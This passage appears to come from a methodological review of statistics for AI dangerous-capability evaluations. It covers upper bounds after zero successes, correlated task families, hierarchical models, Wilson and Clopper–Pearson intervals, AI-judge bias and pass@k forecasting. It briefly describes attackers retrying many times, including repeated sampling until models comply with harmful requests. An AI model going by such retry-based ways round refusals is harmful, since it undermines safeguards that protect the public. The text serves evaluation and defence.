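The pooled bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, holds for the task population only if all tasks are equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that the model always solves 7.2% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its mean success rate is then 7.2%, and there is a 5% chance that a random sample of 40 tasks includes none it can solve. Trying each task ten times would reveal no more than trying it once. Without an assumption about how much tasks differ in difficulty, the upper bound on the mean success rate is therefore 7.2%, the same as for one attempt at each of the 40 tasks.

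The ten attempts do tell the evaluator more about how many tasks the model can solve occasionally. Let s be the share of tasks that it solves at a rate of at least r per attempt. A randomly drawn task has a chance s of being one of these, and ten attempts then produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ or more. The 95% upper bound on s is the solution of

(1 − s × (1 − (1 − r)¹⁰))⁴⁰ = 0.05

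The next table gives this bound for the running example and three other designs, assuming that every attempt fails.

| Design | Tasks solved at a rate of 50% or more | Tasks solved at a rate of 10% or more | Tasks solved at a rate of 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 attempt each | 14% | 72% | No limit |
| 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 7% | 11% | 75% |
| 40 tasks, 100 attempts each | 7% | 7% | 11% |
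| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 1.5% | 7.5% | 75% |

The running example is fairly good evidence against reliable success on many tasks, but the model could still have a 1% chance at three-quarters of them. Ruling out such rare successes requires more attempts in total, and it hardly matters whether they are spread over 40 tasks or 400. The evaluator needs more tasks to rule out reliable success on a few, because with only 40 tasks, no number of attempts brings the upper bound on their share below 7%. Based on the ten hard tasks alone, the model could have a 50% chance at up to 26% of such tasks or a 10% chance at up to 40%, and there is no limit on the share at which it could have a 1% chance.

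Reports should therefore give the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the successes on each task. Kaur describes an incomplete disclosure in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which stated that four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not state how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

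### When the task set is itself the target

Sometimes the question is only about these 40 tasks. An evaluator may want to know whether a new set of tools improves a model's score on them, a developer's policy may set a threshold for the score on a named set, or the tasks may cover every step of some procedure. There is then no wider population to generalize to, so τ² drops out of the variance, which becomes the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the 40 tasks, divided by the 400 attempts. In these cases, more attempts can make the estimate as precise as needed.

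The pooled bound of 0.75% on the mean success rate across these 40 tasks is valid even if the tasks differ in difficulty. The bound for any single task is 26%, and 100 attempts per task would lower it to 3%.

When scores are well above zero, pooling attempts gives intervals that are too narrow for new tasks and too wide for the tasks tested. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems they had tested. In the worked example, the pooled standard error is 2.3 points, while the correct value is 5.0 for new tasks and 1.7 for the tested tasks.

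Safety decisions usually concern the whole population of tasks from which the evaluation's tasks are drawn. Attackers can look for targets on which the model does well, so the share of tasks it can solve may matter more for misuse risk than its mean success rate.

The population of tasks can also be a short list. Suppose an evaluator lists 50 relevant tasks and tests a random 40 of them, with enough attempts at each to detect any that the model can solve. If the model could solve two of the 50, the test would miss both less than 4% of the time. A result with no successes therefore puts the upper bound at one solvable task, or 2% of the list. This bound is tighter than 7.2% because only ten tasks remain untested.

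### Tasks that share a family

The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent draws, but evaluators often write several around one vulnerability, laboratory method or piece of software. Their results then tend to rise and fall together. The usual measure of this is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in results that lies between families. It is 0 if tasks in a family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a model always does equally well on all of them. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

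effective sample size = tasks / (1 + (tasks per family − 1) × intraclass correlation)

The denominator is called the design effect. Attempts at the same task also form a family, and in the worked example their intraclass correlation is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43. The 400 attempts therefore give about as much information as 82 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on two benchmarks. The first contains school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74. In the second benchmark, which contains software repairs from 12 code repositories, the correlation was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave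 only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions that share a rule are highly correlated, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.9. This gives a design effect of about 40, so its thousands of questions provide as much information as roughly 130 independent ones.

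Task variants in dangerous capability evaluations may resemble Qiu's templates more than the repositories. If the correlation between variants of the same task were 0.74, 30 variants of three tasks would provide about as much information as four unrelated tasks. No one has established that figure for biology tasks, but an evaluator who counts the variants as 30 tasks assumes a correlation of zero.

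Suppose the 40 tasks of the running example come from eight families of five, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 for whether the model solves a task at least once in ten attempts. The effective sample size is then 13.3, and substituting it into the zero-success formula raises the bound on pass@10 from 7.2% to 20%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary between families, gives a bound of 16%. If the model always solved either every task in a family or none of them, there would be only eight independent trials, and the bound would be 31%.

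A small task set can't give a reliable estimate of how strong the correlation is, since it may contain only a few families. Qiu instead estimated it from earlier systems' results on the same software tasks. Results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system almost as well as results from ten. But the correlation varied considerably between systems, so the estimate for any particular model is only suitable for planning.

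### Hand-picked tasks

The bounds for the task population all assume that tasks are drawn at random, which hand-picked tasks are not. Milletarì and Kundu call random sampling a modelling assumption and warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Adding more tasks chosen the same way can't correct it either.

Kaur argues that statistics alone cannot solve the problem. A model might fail on every task in the test population and succeed on almost every task in the population that matters. Even a very large test with no successes would then tightly bound the model's success rate on the first population but not on the second. The evaluator also needs an argument that the two populations are similar.

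Task selection can bias the result in either direction. If the chosen tasks are easier than the dangerous activity but need the same skills, failure on them is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than the 7.2% bound suggests. If evaluators removed tasks that earlier models had already solved, the remaining set makes the new model look weaker than it is. Evaluators often do this to keep a benchmark difficult, so it is a serious concern for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

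Treating every hand-picked task set as fixed and reporting only the narrow interval is accurate, but it leaves readers to judge how well the results apply to the wider population of tasks. The wider interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, and an evaluator can present it as a minimum for the real uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues report both intervals because they used the most recent problems available instead of a random sample. A better solution is to list candidate tasks before testing, with a set number of tasks for each skill and difficulty, and choose from the list at random.

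### Hierarchical models in official guidance

Government institutes now recommend *hierarchical models*, which jointly estimate the variation at each level of an evaluation. These models estimate a separate success rate for each task and how much those rates vary, rather than a single rate for the AI model. The estimate for a task with few attempts can then use results from similar tasks. The same approach extends to tasks within families and families within domains.

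Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set out such a framework in *HiBayES*. They applied it to four models on 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, mostly with ten attempts per task. Models usually either passed or failed every attempt at a task. An ordinary binomial model, which gives similar tasks the same success rate, fitted these results poorly. A beta-binomial model fitted them better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations of agents. The *HiBayES* software applies these methods to logs from the institute's own testing tool.

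A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that when the amount of data varied, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps changed a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability matters for small evaluations, although stable estimates can still be wrong.

Keller and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The hierarchical models gave narrower intervals for performance on the wider population of questions than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions. They also showed where the variation came from. NIST gives the example of two groups of questions on which several language models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables, results were consistent for each question but differed more between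 questions, so an evaluator would gain more from adding new questions. On questions about logical validity, repeated attempts at the same question disagreed more, so an evaluator would gain more from repeating attempts. NIST argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, but does not prescribe one formula.

In the running example, the bound on mean success after 400 failures depends heavily on how much tasks are assumed to differ. In a beta-binomial model, it is 0.75% if all tasks are alike and 7.2% if every task is all-or-nothing. It is 2.2% if attempts at the same task have an intraclass correlation of 0.43, as in the worked example, and 4.0% if the correlation is 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems. We can't tell from the 400 failures which of these is right, because without any successes we can't estimate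 how the model's chances vary between tasks. An evaluator who reports a bound below 7.2% for the task population therefore needs other evidence, such as earlier models' results on the same tasks.

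## Simulation studies of error bars for small task sets

When a model solves a few tasks, evaluators usually report its score with an error bar. The usual bar is a *normal interval*, the mean score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the model attempts each of n tasks once and p̂ is the share it solves, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. The average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve around the true rate, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The theorem describes the limit as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee that the approximation is accurate at 40 tasks. The bar also has no width when a model fails every task.

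*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) popularized this method in AI evaluation when most reports on language models gave no error bars. It also gave standard error formulas for questions that come in related groups and for comparing two models on the same questions. Its advice assumed "a large number of questions", and the smallest benchmark in its worked examples had 164. When a model fails every question, the formula for grouped questions also gives a standard error of zero.

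Many published error bars are even narrower. According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), AI companies that show error bars mostly plot one standard error on each side, which gives only about 68% confidence. For a model that solves 2 of 40 tasks, such a bar runs from 1.6% to 8.4%.

### Testing the intervals on simulated models

In a simulation, researchers can check whether an interval contains the true success rate because they set that rate themselves, whereas a real model's true rate is unknown. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true rates at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), or 80,000 sets in all. They then measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained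 the true rate, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

They compared the normal interval with four others:

- The bootstrap resamples the observed results thousands of times, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled averages.
- The Wilson interval contains every rate θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself implies: |p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n). It doesn't collapse at zero, because the spread no longer depends on the observed score.
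- The Clopper–Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the exact bound derived earlier for zero successes. It excludes a rate only if a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one would have less than a 2.5% chance.
- The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and takes the middle 95% of the posterior.

The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage on small sets. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Widening these intervals is a poor remedy, since they were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval instead.

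The next table applies all five methods to 40 tasks with one attempt each.

| Method | 0 of 40 solved | 2 of 40 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 12.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 1.5% to 16.5% |

These intervals are all two-sided, so their upper ends are higher than the one-sided bounds of 7.2% and 14.9% given earlier. The last three methods nearly agree on the upper end, which matters most for a claim that a capability is absent. With two successes, the normal interval includes negative rates, and its upper end is almost five percentage points too low.

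### Models that fail most tasks

One objection to this design is that the simulated models don't resemble those in dangerous capability evaluations. The simulation draws success rates uniformly, so only one model in twenty succeeds less than 5% of the time, whereas a model thought to lack a capability should be in that range. The design also favours the Bayesian interval, whose prior is the distribution that generated the rates. This match guarantees 95% coverage on average, so the interval's good result in the main experiment is not independent evidence for it.

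Bowyer and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the experiment with success rates clustered around 17%, and again with rates fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. (These intervals treat successes and failures symmetrically, so the results for a 95% rate also apply to a 5% one.) The pattern was much the same. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, but less so as the sets grew.

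Coverage at lower rates can be calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 40 independent tasks, it is as follows.

| True success rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| 2% | 55% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 95% |

The objection is therefore correct, but it strengthens the case against the normal interval. The direction of the errors also matters. Nearly all of the normal interval's misses in this table happen when the model fails all 40 tasks and the interval wrongly puts its success rate at exactly zero. The other three methods miss only when the model happens to pass unusually many tasks and the whole interval lies above the true rate, which overstates the danger.

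Arawjo (2026) confirms this in a larger study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. The study tests the candidate methods on simulated pass rates from 2% to 98%. Averaged over those rates, the normal interval's coverage was 69% with 15 tasks and 91% with 100, while Wilson's stayed at about 95%. In the worst combination of pass rate and set size, the normal interval contained the true pass rate 17% of the time and Wilson 91%. The bootstrap did about as badly as the normal interval, and Arawjo strongly advises against using it for sets of fewer than 100 tasks.

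Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The normal interval did better in this test, with 85% coverage at 15 tasks and 95% at 100. It is therefore more reliable on ordinary benchmarks than on tests that models almost always fail.

The evalstats package recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail scores and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, so it can't be used for the ten hard tasks of the running example or the three tasks of ABC-Bench. An evaluator can still calculate an exact bound for such a set, but it will be loose. For a claim of absence, Clopper–Pearson seems the better default, because its guarantee holds at every success rate and its upper limit is less than half a percentage point above Wilson's in the 40-task examples.

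Bowyer and colleagues agree with defenders of the normal interval that it is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets. They deliberately give no minimum size, because it depends on the circumstances. The success rate is one of these. With 500 tasks and a true rate of 1%, the expected number of successes is only five, and the normal interval's coverage is about 87%.

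### Related tasks

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage, with a different success rate for each group. The ordinary normal interval and Miller's version for grouped questions had too little coverage on small sets. So did the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which treat every question as independent. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every size.

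That model is beta-binomial, like the one applied earlier to eight families of five tasks, but it estimates the strength of the correlation instead of fixing it in advance. This works when success rates are high in some groups and low in others, but after 40 failures the interval depends heavily on the prior for the correlation.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer can also argue indirectly that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the previous model was safe to release and the new one is no more capable, the new one should be safe too. The usual evidence is that both models score about the same on the same tasks.

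Testing two models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for both affects both scores equally. Only the tasks on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose results were usually positively correlated, and found that on small task sets the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval that takes the pairing into account.

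Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary task that only the new model solves and one that only the old model solves. Let b be the number of tasks that only the new model solves and c the number that only the old model solves. With B = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and C = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval is

(B − C) ± 1.96 × √((B + C − (B − C)²)/(n + 2))

In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval's worst coverage was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian interval. The gap is small, but it is also easy to calculate the Bonett–Price interval by hand. The table shows Bonett–Price intervals for 40 shared tasks, with the difference in percentage points.

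| Old model solves | New model solves | Solved by both | Normal interval for new minus old | Bonett–Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −6.6 to +6.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −9.9 to +9.9 | −11.4 to +11.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | −0.8 to +15.8 | −3.1 to +17.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | −14.0 to +14.0 | −14.8 to +14.8 |

Two models that both score 30% could therefore have true success rates almost 15 points apart. Treating their results as unrelated would widen that to about 20 points. Even the Bonett–Price interval may be a little too narrow when both models fail every task. If the old model's true rate is zero, the difference equals the new model's rate, for which the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 8.8%.

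In the third row, the new model solves more than twice as many tasks as the old one, yet the interval includes zero. A report could accurately describe this as "no statistically significant improvement", even though the best estimate is a considerable improvement. For the interval to exclude zero, the new model would have to solve five tasks that the old one failed and fail none that the old one solved. In Arawjo's simulations with up to 100 tasks, the Bonett–Price interval excluded zero for only about 20% of small to moderate simulated differences.

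A developer who wants to show that a model is no more capable than an earlier one should instead choose the largest acceptable increase in advance and check that the upper end of the interval is below it. This takes many more tasks. If the models disagree on one task in five, as in the last row, narrowing the interval to five percentage points on each side takes about 300. The developer should also compare the model with the last one tested thoroughly, because several increases too small to detect between consecutive releases can add up to a large one.

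The same imprecision affects elicitation, because evaluators often try several prompts and keep the one that scores best. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages. The top scorer on 20 messages was an inferior prompt 43% of the time.

### Scores given by AI judges

A program can check whether a model found the right flag, but an open-ended answer, such as a laboratory protocol, needs an expert or another AI model to grade it. Arawjo finds that ordinary statistics on an AI judge's scores can be badly wrong even when the judge usually agrees with people. In one simulated case with pass/fail scores, agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), yet tests found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. Adding tasks doesn't remove this error, because the judge may consistently favour one model's style.

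A biased judge can also hide an improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. Over 60 items, the judge's scores showed a change of −0.08 points (interval −1.15 to 0.98). After correction using 15 human-graded items for each prompt, the estimate was a gain of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

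The correction, *prediction-powered inference*, needs human grades for a random sample of the items. In its basic form, the evaluator averages the judge's scores over all items, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores in the sample. The interval allows for uncertainty in both parts. If people grade m of n items and the correlation between human and judge scores is ρ, the result is about as precise as this many human grades:

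m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/n))

If people grade 15 of 40 tasks and ρ² = 0.6, the effective sample size is 24. Grading the other 25 by hand would raise it to the full 40, so a judge saves little work on a set this small. The evalstats package applies the correction only to sets of at least 50 items, and can't yet combine it with repeated attempts.

The correction can also miss the judge's errors when a model appears to fail everything. Suppose the judge marks all 40 answers as failures, and an expert grades 15 at random and agrees each time. The estimated bias is then zero, and the method treats the judge as perfect. But if five of the 40 answers were really successes, the expert's sample would still have an 8% chance of containing none of them. Arawjo suggests adding a few imaginary disagreements in such cases. For a dangerous capability evaluation with only 40 answers, having experts grade them all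 is safer.

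## What repeated runs show about pass@k

The intervals in the previous section mostly describe the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For an attacker who can retry, pass@k matters more, since it is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. Evaluators can estimate it directly only up to the number of attempts they made at each task. Beyond that, the estimate depends on how they assume difficulty varies among the tasks the model hasn't solved.

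### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator could run each task k times and record whether any attempt succeeded, but this gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and use every possible group of k attempts. If c of the n attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

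where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 126 of them leave out the successful attempt, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. The evaluator then averages these estimates over the tasks.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Each group of k attempts has a (1 − p)ᵏ chance of containing only failures, so the share of groups with only failures also averages (1 − p)ᵏ.

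Putting a task's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 10%, which makes its pass@5 41%. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵, which is also 41%. But the model fails all ten attempts about a third of the time, and both the formula and the unbiased estimator then give zero. The unbiased estimator makes up for those zeros by giving higher estimates than the formula when there is a success, so it averages 41%, while the formula averages only 35%.

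Putting the average rate over all tasks into the formula causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one set. In another set, it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 10% on both sets, so the formula gives a pass@10 of 65% for both. That is correct for the first set, but the true pass@10 on the second is still 10%.

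An attacker who makes one attempt at each of ten randomly chosen targets does have a 65% chance of at least one success in either case. Pass@1 is therefore enough to assess an attacker who moves on to a new target after each failure, while pass@k is the measure for one who keeps trying the same target.

The estimate of pass@k becomes noisier as k approaches n, the number of attempts per task. For one task with a 10% success rate and ten attempts, the estimate's standard deviation is 9 percentage points for pass@1 and 48 for pass@10. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k up to k = 100. They also found that the best temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, depends on k. For one model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who uses a low temperature to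 get stable scores may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with many attempts.

### Which threats allow retries

Pass@k fits a threat if the attacker can start again from the same position after a failure and can tell which attempt worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) divides cyber targets by whether the attacker can start again. Someone with a copy of a program can try to reverse-engineer it as often as the budget allows. A login page that locks accounts after several failures doesn't allow this, and for such targets Wei and colleagues set k to 1. An attacker may still be able to scout the target, build a copy and practise on it before making the one real attempt.

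Many threats lie between these extremes. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance q of raising an alarm that ends the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and can keep retrying until a failure raises the alarm. Its chance of succeeding before then is about 50% if one failure in a hundred raises the alarm, but only 9% if one in ten does.

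Hackers usually meet the second condition, because getting into a system or decrypting a message proves that they succeeded. In other fields, correct answers can be much harder to recognise. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the researchers picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

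A laboratory protocol is closer to these mathematics problems than to a hacking task. A person without expertise who collects 100 protocols from a model would have to test them in a laboratory to find one that works. A reasonable k for this threat is the number of protocols the person could test, which may be very small.

If both conditions hold, k depends mainly on money. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by the AI evaluation company Irregular, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. Someone with $1,000 could make about 260 attempts, with a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

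Published cyber evaluations have used much smaller values of k. Wei and colleagues list k = 3 for Cybench, 10 for the British and American government tests of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's own tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attempt in these evaluations also starts from scratch, whereas an attacker can show the model its earlier failures and ask for a different approach.

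Irregular treats a task the model never solves as a likely limit of its capability. That is only reasonable after many attempts, because a model with a 1.7% success rate fails ten attempts in a row 84% of the time. Irregular's advice to report how much the evaluator spent on unsolved tasks is more useful. After ten failures at one task, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, so at $3.81 per run, the evaluator has only shown that a success costs at least $15 on average.

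### Results from 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues also tested models that almost never succeed on the first attempt. These models are very weak by current standards, which makes them useful examples of a model that seems to lack a capability. The next table shows three of the results. MATH consists of mathematics problems, and CodeContests of competitive programming problems.

| Model and problems | pass@1 | pass@10,000 | Chance of failing all 400 attempts in an evaluation like the running example |
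|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% | At least 34% |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | At least 92% |
| Eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes 40 problems drawn at random from the same source, with ten attempts at each. The minimum applies if all problems are equally hard for the model, and any variation in difficulty makes 400 failures more likely. An evaluator who saw only the 400 failures would have little basis for judging whether 10,000 attempts would solve most of the problems, a few or none.

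The 57% may overstate Pythia's mathematical ability, because the scoring checked only the final answer and some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 explanations that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave for correct answers to easier problems and found that over 90% were sound, but this check didn't cover Pythia.

Scoring errors also matter more as k grows. If a scoring program wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, a model that can't do the task at all will have a pass@1,000 of 63%. Wrongly rejecting correct attempts can make a task look impossible. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the easier problems, and that problem's answer key was wrong. Among 122 of the programming problems, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

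### Why the last tasks take so many attempts

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails drops quickly as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. But Brown and colleagues found that the average failure rate over many problems usually fell much more gradually.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the hardest tasks. After many attempts, the model has solved nearly all the tasks on which it has a reasonable chance, so the remaining failures come from tasks with tiny success probabilities. Suppose the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero. The average failure rate after k attempts then falls in proportion to k^(−b), a power law. If b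 is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the failure rate.

The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this pattern among the hardest tasks. The explanation fitted results from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and from attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the allowed attempts. None of the requests formed an extremely resistant group for this model, and its failure rate fell faster than a power law.

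It is hard to conclude from a short evaluation that a model lacks a capability, because a few attempts can't reliably distinguish hard tasks the model rarely solves from tasks it never solves. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail all of its first ten attempts 99% of the time, but it will solve the task at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time.

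### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Running every task thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast pass@k from smaller samples. A common method is to plot the estimates for small k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with this method. The estimates all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are more precise than others. The power law that the straight line assumes may appear only at larger values of k, or not at all. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

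Their alternative is to assume that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes on each task, then calculate

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, since easy tasks reveal little about pass@k when k is large. They tested this on sets of 100 to 200 problems with 10,000 recorded attempts at each, and forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were closer to the recorded results than those of earlier methods. Most of the evidence for the way they allocate attempts comes from simulated data, because its separate effect was hard to isolate in the real data.

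This method doesn't help with the running example. When every task has zero successes, the best-fitting distribution puts all the success probabilities at zero, so the forecast is zero for every k. There are also no easy tasks to skip, so the rule for allocating attempts cycles through all 40.

### What a fixed number of attempts leaves open

Even with some successes, a forecast depends on an assumption that can't be fully checked with the data. In the two earlier task sets with a pass@1 of 10%, the model solves about 10% of tasks when it gets one attempt at each, so adding more tasks will never reveal the difference between the sets. Two attempts per task would reveal it, because the model succeeds twice on 1% of tasks in the first set and 10% in the second.

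Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With n attempts per task, the results determine pass@k only up to k = n, even if the number of tasks is unlimited. For any larger k, two distributions of task difficulty can produce identical results in n attempts but different values of pass@k. This is because the chance of k failures, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a polynomial of degree k in p, and success counts from n attempts determine the averages only of polynomials up to degree n.

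Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt data from Brown and colleagues to measure how much this matters in practice. They calculated what 16 attempts per problem would reveal about failure after 1,000 attempts, assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems. GSM8K, in the third row of the table, is the easier set of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Recorded failure after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts per problem | Highest failure rate divided by lowest | Same range as pass@1,000 |
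|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B on MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 83% to 99.9% |
| Llama-3-70B on MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 92% to 99.997% |
| Llama-3-70B on GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B on CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 | 22% to 50% |

The factor of 2,612 matters least for a claim that the model lacks a capability, because the model solves at least 92% of the problems either way. On CodeContests the factor is only 1.5, yet pass@1,000 could be 22% or 50%, which is a large difference for anyone deciding whether a model is dangerous.

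With 64 attempts per problem, the ranges become very narrow. For the 8B model on MATH, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts must be between 6.6% and 6.8%, though this result still assumes unlimited problems. Singh and Singh also show that the number and difficulty of the hard tasks don't determine how wide the range is. In a constructed example, changing only the easy tasks changed the relative width at 16 attempts by a factor of 28.

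For a real evaluation with a limited number of tasks, they provide a cautious interval that requires no assumption about the distribution of difficulty. Let *a* be the lower end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of tasks that remain unsolved after n attempts. For any k of at least n,

pass@k ≤ 1 − a^(k/n)

In the running example, all 40 tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts at each, so *a* is 0.025^(1/40), or 0.912. The upper limits are 8.8% for pass@10, 60% for pass@100 and 99.99% for pass@1,000. The worst case is a model with a 0.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt. It could plausibly fail all 400 attempts, but an attacker who used it to make 1,000 attempts at each task would solve nearly all of them.

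If every attempt fails, this limit on pass@k depends only on k and the total number of attempts. For example, after 4,000 failures the limit on pass@100 would be 8.8%, whether the attempts came from 40 tasks or 400. Once the model solves some tasks, the number of attempts per task also matters, because extra tasks can't generally determine pass@k when k is larger than that number.

### What an assumption about difficulty adds

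Evaluators can get much tighter estimates by assuming a distribution of task difficulty. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They tested it on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts at each task. In their main comparison, they used five attempts per task to forecast the average of pass@1 to pass@60 and the chance that all 60 attempts succeed.

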